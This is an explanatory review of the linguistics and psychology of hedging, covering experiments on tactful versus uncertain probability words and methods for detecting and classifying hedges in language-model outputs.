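# Telling Uncertainty from Politeness in Language Models' Hedges

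## What hedges are and the two jobs they do

A hedge is a word or phrase that weakens or qualifies a speaker's commitment to a statement. English has a great many of them, from single words such as "perhaps" to whole clauses such as "I may be wrong, but". People hedge constantly in speech and in writing, and so do chatbots, whose language models learn from human text. Here are three sentences a chatbot might write:

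- The bridge was probably finished in 1932.
- You might consider seeing a doctor.
- Perhaps the second paragraph could be shorter.

In the sentence about the bridge, the chatbot uses "probably" to warn the user that the date could be wrong. In the advice about the doctor, a writer who mentions a doctor has usually concluded that the user should see one, and "might consider" turns the instruction into a suggestion that the user can easily decline. The writer who comments on the paragraph may be entirely sure that it is too long, and use "perhaps" and "could" to soften the criticism. But "perhaps" can also express doubt, as in "The bridge was perhaps finished in 1932", so nobody can tell its purpose from the word alone.

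An epistemic (knowledge-related) hedge expresses the speaker's doubt about whether a claim is true. A social hedge softens a statement's effect on the listener or protects the speaker, however confident the speaker is. Linguists developed this distinction slowly, starting from a problem in logic that involved neither doubt nor politeness.

### Fuzzy categories and the speaker's commitment

Linguists' use of the term goes back to George Lakoff's work in the early 1970s. Logicians had mostly treated a sentence as either true or false. Lakoff (1973), in *Hedges*, objected that people do not treat categories so neatly, citing experiments in which the psychologist Eleanor Rosch Heider asked people to rank animals by how closely they matched the ideal of a bird. Robins ranked highest and bats lowest, with chickens above penguins in between. Lakoff described this using fuzzy set theory, in which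 a thing belongs to a set to some degree between 0 and 1, and treated a sentence placing the thing in that set as true to the same degree. On Lakoff's rough figures for American men, someone who is 5 feet 7 inches is tall to degree 0.3, and someone who is 5 feet 11 is tall to degree 0.8.

Hedges, in this scheme, are "words whose job is to make things fuzzier or less fuzzy", and each one changes the curve that relates a man's height to how true it is to call him tall. A man must be taller for "very tall" to be as true of him as "tall". "Sort of tall" is most true of men of middling height, and its truth drops sharply for men who really are tall. The same drop explains why "A robin is sort of a bird" is false, while "A penguin is sort of a bird" is true or close to it.

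A speaker who calls a penguin "sort of a bird" may know everything about penguins. Lakoff's list of more than sixty hedges even includes "very" and "really", which strengthen a description. Late in the paper, though, Lakoff turned to a sergeant who tells a private, "You might want to close that window". The sergeant has essentially given an order, though not strictly speaking. Lakoff also cited two examples from the linguist Robin Lakoff, the hedged assertion "I suppose that Harry is coming" and the softened request "Won't you open the door?" These examples show in outline both functions of the chatbot's hedges, expressing uncertainty and being polite, which Lakoff left for others to investigate.

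*Hedged performatives* (Fraser, 1975) examines sentences such as "I must advise you to remain quiet", in which a modal verb comes before a verb that performs the act it names, like "advise" or "promise". The speaker still gives the advice, but *Hedging* (Markkanen and Schröder, 1997) explains that "must" removes some of the speaker's responsibility for giving it. With such examples, the study of hedges had moved from what a sentence describes to what a speaker takes responsibility for by saying it.

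Prince, Frader and Bosk (1982), in *On hedging in physician-physician discourse*, analysed how physicians talked to one another in a large pediatric intensive-care unit, and found a high degree of uncertainty about both the medicine and its emotional and ethical side. They divided the physicians' hedges into approximators and shields. An approximator changes the content of the claim, as in "His feet were sort of blue", while a shield changes only the speaker's commitment to it, as in "I think his feet were blue". Some shields mark the speaker's lack of commitment, and others, such as "according to her estimates", attribute responsibility for the claim to someone else.

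If the bridge opened in 1934, a chatbot that wrote "finished around 1932" was right, because it committed itself fully to an approximate date. One that wrote "probably finished in 1932" guessed an exact year with partial commitment, and the guess was wrong. The two kinds of hedge are harder to separate in practice, because a speaker who has forgotten the exact year will often say "around". Markkanen and Schröder agree with an earlier critic, Skelton, that the division can be sustained only in the abstract, and they ask what it achieves besides leaving less data to analyse.

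It does isolate commitment, which is what matters to a user deciding whether to rely on an answer, but it does not separate doubt from tact. "I think that is incorrect" is a shield whether the speaker is a student who is guessing or a teacher who has the answer key.

Benton and van Elswyk (2020), in *Hedged Assertion*, explain how a hedge weakens a speaker's commitment. They distinguish the content of an assertion, which is the proposition put forward, from its force, which is how far the speaker takes responsibility for that proposition. "Jane left the party" and "Jane left the party, I think" have the same content but differ in force. On their account, the hedge weakens the force by conveying that the speaker does not know. Their evidence is what people can naturally add to a hedged sentence. "Jane left the party, perhaps, but I don't know" is fine, whereas "Jane left the party, perhaps;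 indeed, I know this" is bizarre. The account fits epistemic hedges very well but fits the teacher with the answer key badly, because the teacher does know and must be hedging for some other reason.

### Face

The usual explanation is politeness, and the standard theory of politeness is Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson's, published in 1978 and revised in 1987. They built it on the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of face. Face is a person's public self-esteem and wish not to be imposed on. Brown and Levinson called the wish for approval positive face and the wish to act unimpeded negative face. Face threat is the degree to which a statement, such as criticism or bad news, endangers someone's face. Telling a user that a paragraph is too long threatens positive face. Telling the user to see a doctor threatens negative face, because it presumes to direct the user's actions.

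Speakers can reduce a threat in several ways, and Brown and Levinson discussed hedging mainly under negative politeness, which respects the listener's wish to be left alone. A speaker who hedges avoids presuming that the listener already wants or believes what the speaker puts forward. In Brown and Levinson's theory, how much politeness a speaker needs depends on the balance of power between the two people, the social distance between them, and how large an imposition the act counts as.

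The speaker's confidence is not one of those variables. If the theory is right, social hedges should vary with the setting even when the speaker's knowledge stays the same, while epistemic hedges should depend on that knowledge. Research on tutoring offers some support. *How About Kind of Generating Hedges using End-to-End Neural Models?* (Abulimiti, Clavel and Cassell, 2023) cites earlier work which found that confident teenage tutors hedged more when they had little rapport with the pupil.

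Hedges in scientific papers often report the strength of the evidence, but they can also express tact. Markkanen and Schröder describe the linguist Greg Myers's argument that such hedges reflect the relation between writer and readers more than the probability of the claim. On this view, a scientist hedges a new result because it would be presumptuous to treat it as established before colleagues have accepted it. That seems too strong as a general rule, given how much of science really is uncertain, but it is a good reason not to assume that a hedge on a factual claim must be epistemic.

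### Why a list of words will not do

Linguists have tried to list hedging words, but their lists do not agree. In 1980 Fraser kept "hedge" for expressions like "kind of" and "sort of", but by 2010 was treating hedging as a rhetorical strategy that speakers can use to reduce the force of almost any expression. Other writers have added the passive voice, questions, and even the article in "one solution is". In 1997 Peter Crompton responded to these additions by calling for a narrower class, and suggested starting from the sentence patterns in which hedges commonly occur. Markkanen and Schröder, who favour the broad view, conclude that words become hedges only through context. Neither the narrow nor the broad view gives an analyst a reliable list of words to search for.

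The same words can be a hedge in one context and not in another. In *Training LLMs to Recognize Hedges in Spontaneous Narratives*, Paige, Soubki and colleagues (2024) marked the hedges in transcripts of people retelling a Road Runner cartoon. They had to exclude "just" where it meant "only" and "like" where it made a comparison. In "I think it's a little odd", "I think" is often a hedge, but it may not be one in a reply to "So what do you think?", because the speaker is only answering the question. Stress can matter too. In "I think he'll win!", a speaker who stresses "I" is taking a side, while one who stresses "think" is wavering.

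An epistemic marker is any word or phrase that expresses a degree of certainty, whatever its function in the sentence. Even the function of a plain marker like "probably" depends on what the speaker is talking about. Benton and van Elswyk compare two conversations that both contain "Jane probably left the party". In the first, the sentence answers "Who left the party?", and "probably" hedges a claim about Jane. A listener can object that only Jack left. In the second, the sentence answers "Who probably left the party?", and the natural objection is that Jane's leaving was highly improbable. Here the probability is part of the claim, and the speaker may commit to it without reserve, as a weather forecaster commits to a 70 percent chance of rain.

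### Cases that fit neither definition well

Frequency words raise the same difficulty. "The lake usually freezes in January" describes how often the lake freezes. A chatbot with a century of records in its training data could be certain of it, and dropping "usually" would make the sentence false. Lakoff's list includes "often" and "typically", which makes sense for a study of fuzzy categories, but a count of epistemic hedges that includes them will include accurate descriptions as expressions of doubt. But people also use "usually" as a soft "I think", as when someone who half remembers a shop's opening hours says it usually closes at six.

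Advice can leave a choice open because the choice really is open. In "You could take the train or the bus," the word "could" introduces two options and neither reports doubt nor spares anyone's feelings. The sentence about the doctor is harder to classify. "You might consider seeing a doctor" may be an honest description of something optional for a user with a mild cough, but for a user with chest pain the same words are a softened instruction.

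Other hedges shield the speaker from blame. Markkanen and Schröder stress that a speaker who fears being proved wrong can say afterwards that the claim was only tentative. A chatbot that attached "This may not apply in your situation" to every answer about tax would be hedging in this way. Such a hedge counts as social by definition, since it appears however confident the speaker is. But the label fits awkwardly, because the hedge does the listener no kindness and fear of being wrong often begins in real doubt. It is also unclear whether a chatbot has any face to save. The company that runs it more plausibly has something to lose.

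A hedge can do both jobs at once. A junior doctor who tells a consultant "I think that dose may be too high" could well be both unsure of the dose and wary of correcting a superior. The doctor might still hedge after looking up the dose, or when speaking to a friend instead of the consultant. Markkanen and Schröder suggest that all communication involves both a wish to show deference and a wish to protect oneself, in varying proportions. So "epistemic" and "social" are better understood as functions that a hedge can have, separately or together, than as exclusive categories.

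### What the reader loses

Intrinsic confidence is how strongly a model favors an answer, estimated separately from the wording it uses. Epistemic hedges should appear when intrinsic confidence is low and disappear when it is high, but there is no reason to expect this pattern in social hedges.

In conversation, a listener can often judge what a hedge means from tone of voice, or from years of knowing that a particular colleague says "perhaps" about everything. A user reading text on a screen has only the wording. Some systems do not try to distinguish the two functions. Abulimiti and colleagues, who trained models to hedge as young tutors do, merged all the types of hedge into one class, leaving only "hedge" and "non-hedge", because every type softens an utterance. That simplification is sensible for their purpose, but in a chatbot that people consult for facts it would discard the distinction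 users most need.

Polite hedges make hedging less useful as a warning. Suppose a chatbot makes 100 statements and hedges only the 20 in which it has low confidence. Every hedge is then a warning. If it also hedges 30 of the 80 statements in which it has high confidence, just to be polite, the user sees 50 hedges, only 20 of which signal doubt. A user who checks every hedged statement will check 30 in which the chatbot had high confidence, and a user who gives up checking will miss all 20 warnings.

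Mistaking politeness for uncertainty can do more harm than the reverse. A user with chest pain who takes "you might consider seeing a doctor" as a sign that the chatbot is unsure may delay getting care.

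## How people hedge from tact and from doubt

People also make the opposite mistake and take a speaker's doubt for tact, most of all when the news is bad. When a doctor calls an illness "possible", patients tend to think it more likely if it is serious than if it is mild, even when the two illnesses are equally common. Weber and Hilton, who reported this "severity effect" in 1990, attributed it to worry, which might draw a patient's attention to the higher probabilities the word could cover. Jean-François Bonnefon and Gaëlle Villejoubert suspected politeness instead. Patients who expect doctors to soften bad news may correct for this by hearing "possibly" as something closer to "probably".

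### How listeners read "possibly"

In the first experiment of *Communicating Likelihood and Managing Face* (Bonnefon and Villejoubert, 2005), 112 business students read eight sentences hedged with either "possibly" or "probably". Four were neutral, such as a forecast of a snowstorm in Scotland, and four were criticisms or impositions, such as "You have made a big mistake". For each sentence, the students rated how well every percentage from 10 to 100 matched what the speaker might have in mind. For "possibly", the highest-rated percentage averaged 58% in the neutral sentences and 70% in the criticisms and impositions. For "probably", the averages were 67% and 80%.

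Those sentences differed in more than their threat to the listener. As Bonnefon and Villejoubert acknowledged, every threatening sentence, but no neutral one, began with "You" or "Your". A speaker can also know better whether a friend made a mistake than whether it will snow next week.

In their next experiment, reported in *Tactful or Doubtful?*, Bonnefon and Villejoubert (2006) kept the sentence the same and changed only the illness. They asked 810 adults in France to imagine their family doctor telling them that they would "possibly" suffer from insomnia soon, and saying the same about deafness. Both conditions had an incidence of about 4% in France, so base rates gave no reason to think one more likely than the other. Participants rated the ten percentages again, this time by how well each matched what the doctor thought. The ratings form a curve like Lakoff's for "tall", with probabilities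 in place of heights. Participants then said which condition was worse news, and whether the doctor had said "possible" because he was unsure or because he wanted to break the news tactfully.

The mean peak was .67 for deafness and .59 for insomnia. Sixty percent of participants thought the doctor was being tactful about deafness, compared with 17.4% for insomnia. For both conditions, participants who thought the doctor was being tactful inferred a higher probability than those who thought the doctor was unsure. The mean peaks were .74 versus .55 for deafness and .71 versus .57 for insomnia. Among the 295 participants who thought the doctor was unsure both times, the severity effect disappeared, with peaks of .56 for deafness and .57 for insomnia.

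These figures imply that the severity effect came almost entirely from how many people heard tact. If only 17.4% had heard tact in the sentence about deafness, and each group had kept its own average, the overall peak for deafness would have been about .58, practically the same as for insomnia.

The participants chose their own interpretations, though, so the experiment does not establish which judgement came first. Someone who already thought deafness likely, perhaps out of worry, could have concluded afterwards that the doctor was sugar-coating the news. Sirota and Juanchich (2015), in *A direct and comprehensive test of two postulates of politeness theory*, point out that the link appeared in later experiments whether researchers asked about the motive or the probability first. That makes the worry explanation less likely without ruling it out.

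Two design choices may also have made the result look clearer than it would be in ordinary life. First, Bonnefon and Villejoubert excluded 131 people who judged insomnia to be worse news than deafness. This makes sense because their theory concerns what the listener finds threatening, but those people would have provided a good test, since the effect should have been reversed for them. Second, the question about motive offered only two answers, so participants who thought the doctor was both unsure and tactful had to pick one, and nobody could answer that the doctor was protecting himself. Juanchich, Sirota and Butler (2012) proposed this third motive, the wish to avoid blame for a wrong prediction, in *The perceived functions of linguistic risk quantifiers and their effect on risk*. Their participants took it to be the speaker's main motive in giving bad news.

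A doctor who gives a number can still be heard as tactful. In *To what extent do politeness expectations shape risk perception?*, Sirota and Juanchich ran four experiments with statements such as "there is a 50% probability that your stocks will lose their value". Listeners who thought the speaker was being polite or cautious took the risk to be higher than the stated figure. But recognising tact does not always raise the perceived risk. Clelland's doctoral thesis, *Understanding how Pragmatic Factors influence Ambiguity in the Production and Comprehension of health information* (2022), tested the phrase "a few people" with severe side effects. Readers considered the phrase tactful but did not think the side effect any more likely.

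The inflated probability can carry over into what patients conclude about their treatment, though the differences are small. In *Facework and uncertain reasoning in health communication* (Pighin and Bonnefon, 2011), a doctor says that a patient will change therapy if the pain increases, and that an increase is possible. In other versions, the doctor says the same about a decrease. Fifty students rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the patient would change therapy, or that a similar consequence would follow in a second story. Their ratings averaged 3.6 after the bad news and 3.2 after the good. Among 532 pregnant women in Italy, the averages were 3.6 and 3.4. The students' most common answer after either kind of news was "possible", the word the doctor had used.

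Listeners have reason to expect tact. Bonnefon and Villejoubert cite a study by Youmans (2001), which found that speakers of American English used 787 probability terms in every 20,000 words, or about one word in 25. Youmans judged that 39% of these terms were used to manage face, not to communicate likelihood.

### Speakers who choose from a list

Youmans had to infer each speaker's motive from the conversation, but an experimenter can assign it. In *Do people really say it is "likely" when they believe it is only "possible"?*, Juanchich and Sirota (2013) asked people to tell a friend about a risk, such as a 50% chance that the friend's car would break down, by picking a phrase from a list. They told participants to be informative, to soften the news or to avoid blame. Participants chose phrases that conveyed a lower probability when told to soften the news or avoid blame. When each participant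 received only one of the three instructions, the drop was clear only among those told to soften the news.

With good news, tact raised the stated probability instead of lowering it. When telling a new neighbour how likely they were to find a decent used car for under $500, tactful speakers gave a higher probability than informative speakers did. So a tactful speaker moves the probability towards what the listener hopes to hear, and a study that looked only for weaker wording would miss the effect of tact on good news.

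The experiment showed that people know how to use probability phrases tactfully. How often they do so unprompted remains unknown, because telling people to soften bad news is close to telling them to pick a weaker phrase.

Sirota and Juanchich therefore left the instruction out. They gave 132 Americans two situations, one about a friend's car and one about a friend's investments, each with a 50% risk. For each situation, participants picked one of seven phrases, ranging from "a very small probability" through "evenly probable" to "quite probable", and only then reported why they had picked it. Each person reported two motives, and 41.6% of these motives were face-managing, meaning either tact or caution about being wrong. The choices for both situations combined, excluding 18 answers that named some other motive, were as follows.

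| Reported motive | Phrase below 50% | "Evenly probable" | Phrase above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| To be informative (136 answers) | 10% | 56% | 35% |
| To be tactful (69 answers) | 39% | 29% | 32% |
| To be cautious (41 answers) | 44% | 20% | 37% |

Tactful and cautious speakers were about four times as likely as informative ones to understate the risk. But many cautious speakers overstated it, which is reasonable if they expected the friend to blame them for a breakdown they had played down. Speakers who hedge to protect themselves may therefore sound less sure or more sure than the evidence warrants.

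People disagree about what such phrases mean, so Sirota and Juanchich also asked each participant to assign a number to every phrase. By those numbers, the informative speakers conveyed an average risk of about 57%, the tactful speakers about 7 points less, and the cautious speakers about 12 points less. The true risk was 50%, so the tactful speakers came closest on average, even though fewer of them picked the accurate phrase. Informative speakers are therefore an imperfect standard of honesty, at least on a verbal scale.

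The speakers mostly said they meant to inform, whereas listeners in the earlier research mostly suspected speakers of protecting themselves. Sirota and Juanchich offer two explanations. The listeners were judging experts, who may have more to lose from a wrong prediction than a friend does. People may also assume their own motives are better than other people's. A motive that someone reports after choosing a phrase could be a justification they came up with later.

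### Writing freely

*Politeness and the communication of uncertainty when breaking bad news* (Clelland and Haigh, 2023) describes a study by Holtgraves and Perdew (2016) that let people use their own words, as they would in conversation, instead of choosing from seven phrases. Participants imagined that a friend was failing at university and that they were 20%, 50% or 80% certain that drinking and partying were the cause. Some had to say this to the friend and others to a third party.

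Holtgraves and Perdew planned to count hedges and dispreferred markers, which are phrases that announce or regret bad news without weakening the claim, such as "unfortunately" or "I am afraid to say". Participants used too few of either for a reliable analysis, so the researchers instead scored how far each message departed from a blunt statement like "you're partying too much". Participants were more indirect with the friend than with the third party. One indirect message was "Well I'd be failing too if I partied that often", which makes the point without a hedge like "maybe". Other participants then read the messages and took the more indirect ones to convey a lower probability.

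Holtgraves and Perdew thought a formal situation would bring out more explicit hedges, and Clelland and Haigh set out to create one. Their participants, none of whom had worked as health professionals, imagined being a medical specialist and wrote a letter giving a diagnosis. The six diseases, which included multiple sclerosis and Alzheimer's, have no definitive test. All the instructions said the disease was hard to diagnose, but half added "so you are uncertain" and half added "but you are certain". Some participants wrote to the patient, where the face threat was high, and others to the patient's family doctor, where it was low.

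The experiment has a 2×2 design, with four conditions that combine the writer's certainty (certain or uncertain) with the reader (patient or doctor). This lets the experimenters change one factor while keeping the other the same. If people hedge from tact as well as from doubt, letters to patients should contain more hedges than letters to doctors, even when the writer is certain of the diagnosis.

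Clelland and Haigh analysed 200 letters. They planned to count the hedges with software but, for the same reasons as the linguists, could not draw up a complete list of words to search for. Instead, a coder who did not know the hypotheses marked the letters by hand from written definitions, and Clelland reviewed the marking. The coder found 683 hedges. The review added 195 and removed 5, so the coder had missed more than a fifth of the final total. A second coder, working independently, agreed well with the final counts, with correlations of .85 for hedges and .93 for dispreferred markers (1 would be perfect).

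Uncertainty had a large effect on hedging (Cohen's f = 0.53, where 0.25 counts as medium). Writers who were uncertain used an average of 5.58 hedges per letter, compared with 2.97 for writers who were certain. Writing to the patient instead of the doctor raised the number of hedges only slightly (f = 0.10), and the difference was not statistically significant (p = .080).

That result does not rule out tactful hedging. Clelland and Haigh recruited enough people to detect a medium-sized effect, but could easily have missed a small one. However, letters to patients were also longer, at about 101 words against 80, so length alone might explain even the slight rise in hedges.

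Dispreferred markers showed the reverse pattern. Letters to patients contained 1.24 of them on average, nearly three times the 0.43 in letters to doctors, and the patient letters' extra length explains far less than this difference. The writer's certainty did not significantly affect the number of markers. Participants did not routinely apologise for being unsure, as in "I'm sorry I can't be more certain". In these letters, people expressed doubt mainly through hedges and tact mainly through apologies and warnings of bad news, which do not weaken the diagnosis.

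Being tactful and uncertain at once seemed to take more effort. Uncertain writers spent about 559 seconds on a letter to a patient and 420 on a letter to a doctor. For writers who were certain, the reader made no significant difference to the time spent. The evidence for this extra effort is weaker than the evidence on word choice, because the comparison only just passed the researchers' threshold for significance.

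Another 200 people each read one letter and rated it from 0 to 100. They put the probability that the patient had the disease at 63 when the writer was uncertain and 70 when the writer was certain. Letters to patients and to doctors received similar ratings for probability and for how certain the specialist seemed, so the apologies apparently did not make the diagnosis sound doubtful. But letters with more hedges seemed both less certain and more polite. Readers apparently took hedges partly as politeness, even though most of the variation in hedging came from doubt.

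### Why lists and letters give different answers

Someone who picks a phrase from a list can be tactful only by choosing a weaker probability. Sirota and Juanchich's participants could not apologise, explain, or suggest having a mechanic look at the car. A letter writer can do all of these, and some of Clelland and Haigh's participants fully described the disease or gave a helpline number. If people prefer those methods when they have them, experiments with lists will exaggerate how much tact affects probability words in ordinary writing.

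The two methods also measure different things. An experiment with a list measures how strong a phrase people choose, while Clelland and Haigh counted hedges. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, a review of research on how people express uncertainty, describes a doctor who says a tumour is "possibly" malignant when it probably is, and says "probably" only when it almost certainly is. That doctor understates every diagnosis to patients, yet uses one hedge per sentence, as in a frank letter to a colleague. Letters to patients could therefore contain weaker hedges without containing more of them. Readers rated the diagnosis about equally probable whoever the letter was addressed to, which is some evidence against this. A study that recorded both the number and the strength of hedges would be better than either method alone.

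Some of the softening may also be in words that neither method covered. In other experiments for the thesis, Clelland found that people used "some" and "many" to play down a threat to health. "Some patients lose their hearing" is a claim about how many patients do, so a coder looking for doubt about whether the claim is true could reasonably pass over it.

The evidence for tactful hedging is somewhat stronger in speech, where people have less time to plan than in a letter, cannot revise, and have to watch the other person's reaction. Chu, Tobin and colleagues, in *Encoding and Decoding Hidden Meanings in Face-to-Face Communication*, had 34 students answer awkward questions from a person sitting opposite them who was secretly working with the experimenters. In one case, a friend asked whether a running team was likely to accept him. The students had to break the bad news directly, break it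 indirectly without hurting the friend's feelings, or tell a white lie. For comparison, they also gave factual answers to neutral questions. The features that most distinguished the indirect replies included words such as "probably", "might" and "I guess", phrases like "well" and "you know", and a tilt of the head.

The students already knew the bad news, so these hedges are hard to explain as doubt. But the experimenters had told them to be indirect, just as Juanchich and Sirota had told their participants to be tactful. The analysis also recorded only whether a reply contained a hedge, and indirect replies had more room for one, at about 17 words against 11 for direct replies. Length is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because neutral answers averaged 15 words. Together with the letters, the experiment suggests that people readily hedge from tact when asked to be indirect, but do so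 much less reliably when they can choose their own way of being kind.

### Hedges from writers who were certain

The writers who were certain still used about three hedges per letter. They wrote 93 of the 200 letters and, going by the averages, about 276 of the 873 hedges, or nearly a third. Neither the experimenters' instruction to be certain nor the choice of a doctor as reader eliminated their hedges.

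Several explanations are plausible, and the experiment cannot distinguish between them. The coders counted hedges throughout the letter, including any about the cause of the symptoms or the outlook, and a specialist can be sure of a diagnosis but unsure of the outlook. The instructions also mentioned that the disease was hard to diagnose, which may have left some writers less certain than the experimenters intended. Others may have been imitating how they think specialists write.

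Another possibility is that writers are polite out of habit. Someone who softens every letter, whoever the reader is, will use social hedges but won't add more when the face threat rises. This could help reconcile the letters with Youmans's 39%. Youmans estimated what share of probability terms serve politeness at all, whereas Clelland and Haigh measured how much hedging changes with the reader, and that change can be small even when writers use many social hedges.

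On average, readers of the letters rated the certain specialists' certainty at only 75 out of 100, although the instructions had left those specialists in no doubt. They rated the uncertain specialists at 56, so they could still tell the two groups apart.

The number of hedges in a single letter is therefore a poor measure of doubt. More than half of the hedges in an average uncertain letter would probably have been there even if the writer had been sure. The writer's uncertainty added an average of 2.61 hedges, a difference that shows up only when otherwise identical letters are compared. A researcher who gives a language model the same four writing tasks should likewise compare its letters with one another.

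## Labelling each hedge by its function

Before comparing letters in this way, a researcher has to find the hedges in each one and decide whether each hedge expresses doubt or tact. Software can now find hedges fairly well, but most of it doesn't sort them into types. The few systems that do mostly go by wording, and the same wording can serve either purpose.

### Word lists

The simplest method is to count phrases from a list. *Emergent Convergence in Multi-Agent LLM Annotation* (2025) uses a list of 70 phrases to score how confident language models sound. The list includes "might" and "I guess", but also "relatively", "reportedly" and "one might argue". The paper associates these phrases with uncertainty, mitigation or speculation, but counts them all equally as hedging. A model that only became more polite would therefore appear less confident.

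A more selective list comes from a study of moral advice. van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, had four models judge 2,939 disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Their hedges were forms of "seem" and "appear", plus "might", "could", "may", "perhaps", "possibly", "maybe", "probably", "likely", "unclear" and "uncertain". They also listed boosters, which are words that express confidence, such as "clearly" and "definitely". They then scored each explanation:

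net stance = (boosters − hedges) ÷ words × 100

A 50-word explanation with one booster and two hedges scores −2. The researchers ignored any marker with "not", "never" or a similar word in the three words before it, so that "not clearly" would not count as confidence.

The researchers also checked doubtful candidates by hand. In a random sample of 200 uses of "reasonable", "understandable" and "valid", they found no hedges. About two-thirds were plain assertions such as "Your reaction is reasonable". They also left out "would" and "should", which they took to express obligations or hypothetical cases. This kind of checking is worth doing for any list of hedges, since it removes words that would otherwise dominate the count.

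However, it does not distinguish hedges by function. Suppose a model writes "Your sister may not have known about the party", "It might help to apologise" and "You could have told her sooner". The first expresses doubt about a fact, the second softens advice, and the third is a criticism, yet each contains one listed hedge. "I think you were unfair" and "I would suggest an apology" contain no listed hedge. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that their method treats every use of a word alike and only partly captures longer phrases.

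This limits what they can conclude from their results. When they rewrote the disputes in the third person, the explanations became more confident by 0.082 markers per 100 words, or about one hedge fewer in every 1,200 words. Only a very large sample could reveal a shift that small. The models may have been surer of their judgements when the story was told neutrally, or they may have needed less tact because they were no longer answering the person they were judging. Either cause would change the count in the same way.

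Rules about context can improve a list of hedges. *Using Hedge Detection to Improve Committed Belief Tagging* (Ulinski, Benjamin and Hirschberg, 2018) lists 117 possible hedges and gives rules for many of the ambiguous ones. Under these rules, "about" is a hedge in "about 10 million packages" but not in "talk about Mark", and "completely" is a hedge only with a negation, as in "That isn't completely true".

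They tested the rules in a program that tags how committed forum writers are to their claims. They scored the program by its F1, which combines precision (the share of its tags that are correct) with recall (the share of real cases that it finds). On claims that the writer considered possible but not certain, the program's F1 was 23.7 out of 100 without any information about hedges, 26.0 with the plain list and 30.4 with the rules. Even with the rules, the program missed nearly four in five of those claims.

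The rules determine whether a word is a hedge, not why the writer used it. For example, Ulinski and colleagues treat "should" as a hedge unless it goes with "have". They therefore count it as a hedge in both "It should be rainy tomorrow", which is a forecast, and "You should apologise", which is an instruction.

### Trained classifiers

A classifier learns from examples that people have labelled, so flaws in their labels carry over into its categories. Raphalen, Clavel and Cassell (2023), in *You might think about slightly revising the title*, worked with recordings of 24 American teenagers who taught one another algebra. Four coders had already sorted the clauses into types, including apologies, "subjectivizers" such as "I would divide by two", and qualifying words such as "actually". Their agreement was above .7 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance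 would produce. But Raphalen and colleagues found that the coders had treated almost every clause containing "just" or "would" as a hedge, including "I would kill you!" Two annotators then relabelled the doubtful clauses.

Abulimiti and colleagues report that the resulting classifier reached an F1 of .97 out of 1, averaged over the types and weighted by how common each one is. Most of that score comes from recognising clauses without hedges, which made up 21,192 of the 23,156 clauses. A program that labelled every clause "not hedged" would do clearly worse than the classifier, but it would still score about .87 on the same measure.

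Its types also don't separate doubt from tact. The coding manual defines subjectivizers as words that reduce "intensity or certainty", which covers both. A tutor's "I think you have to add ten to both sides" gets the same label whether the tutor is unsure or being tactful.

Paige and colleagues compared a trained classifier with a prompted model on the Roadrunner corpus, which they built from people's retellings of a cartoon. About a quarter of its 5,508 lines contain a hedge. The researchers trained BERT, a small and fairly old language model, on part of the corpus, and prompted GPT-4o to list the hedges in each line, with and without three worked examples.

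| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on the corpus | .88 | .93 | .91 |
| GPT-4o, with worked examples | .61 | .85 | .71 |
| GPT-4o, without worked examples | .43 | .71 | .54 |

Even with the examples, nearly four in ten of the expressions GPT-4o labelled as hedges were not hedges according to the human labels. Of 100 sampled errors, 37 were hesitation sounds such as "uh", which the researchers had deliberately excluded. These results date from 2024, and newer models would probably do better.

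One person labelled the whole corpus, and a second labelled a tenth of it as a check. They agreed almost perfectly on that tenth, with a Cohen's kappa of .985 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Yet when the researchers examined 100 of BERT's apparent errors, they concluded that 34 were mistakes in the human labels. Coders who agree can still make the same mistakes, and nine-tenths of the labels came from one person alone. Some cases, such as "he just hits the ground", may have no correct label unless the coder can hear the speaker's intonation.

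The corpus records only whether a hedge is present, not its function. People retelling a cartoon rarely have to deliver bad news, so the corpus probably contains few tactful hedges. To learn to sort a chatbot's hedges, a classifier would need examples of advice and criticism with each hedge labelled by function.

### Language models as judges

A prompted model can find hedges missing from a predefined list. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) uses a model to extract hedges from answers, such as "1964 is what comes to mind" and "August 2011 sounds familiar". The researchers ask for phrases that would fit into any sentence on any topic. This suits a study of what the phrases mean in general, but it leaves out the claim being hedged and who is reading it, which a coder needs to know to recognise tact.

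A model that judges politeness can make the opposite mistake and treat uncertainty as politeness. *T-FIX* (Havaldar, You et al., 2025) tested whether models explain their answers as experts would. In one task, models rated how polite a piece of conversation was and gave their reasons. GPT-5-mini then scored those reasons against a psychologist-approved list of politeness strategies. Experts who reviewed the scores trusted GPT-5-mini on explicit cues such as "please" and "thank you", but found that it too readily accepted "I think", "maybe" and "could you" as signs of politeness.

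The experts reviewed only 10 to 20 examples for the task, and Havaldar and colleagues give no error rate for hedges. Their kappa of .66 for the politeness task measures how well two annotators agreed when checking the scoring process, so it provides little evidence of how well anyone can label hedges.

A model can also miss a judgement that is phrased tactfully. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva let their models give advice freely and had GPT-4.1-mini sort the replies by whom they blamed. In a sample of 59 replies, it found no verdict in 40%, whereas two human coders found none in 15% and 19%. The researchers suspect that it mistook hedged advice for a refusal to judge. "You might want to hear her side" can imply that the user was unfair, and a model that treats "might" as indecision will miss the criticism.

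The wording of the task may contribute to both errors. A model asked to identify politeness could well label an ambiguous "maybe" as polite, and the same model might label it as uncertain if asked to identify uncertainty. It would be sensible to ask about uncertainty and politeness in separate prompts, and to allow "no" as an answer to both.

There is some evidence that judges can look past wording. van Nuenen and Sachdeva had two people read 100 passages of models' reasoning and decide whether each model had seriously reconsidered its verdict or only hedged superficially. The two readers agreed with a kappa of .77. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with human labels somewhat less well, at .66 in one check and .58 in another. Seriously reconsidering a verdict differs from doubting a fact, but recognising either requires a similar judgement about a hedge's function.

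### "Genuine" and "performed" hesitancy

Bakhshi (2026), in *Saying More Than They Know*, sorts expressions of uncertainty into two kinds. "Genuine" markers tie a claim to evidence or give it a definite strength, as in "judging by the biopsy results" or "probably". "Performed" markers, such as "deeply nuanced" and "It depends on how one defines causation", sound thoughtful but do not identify what is uncertain.

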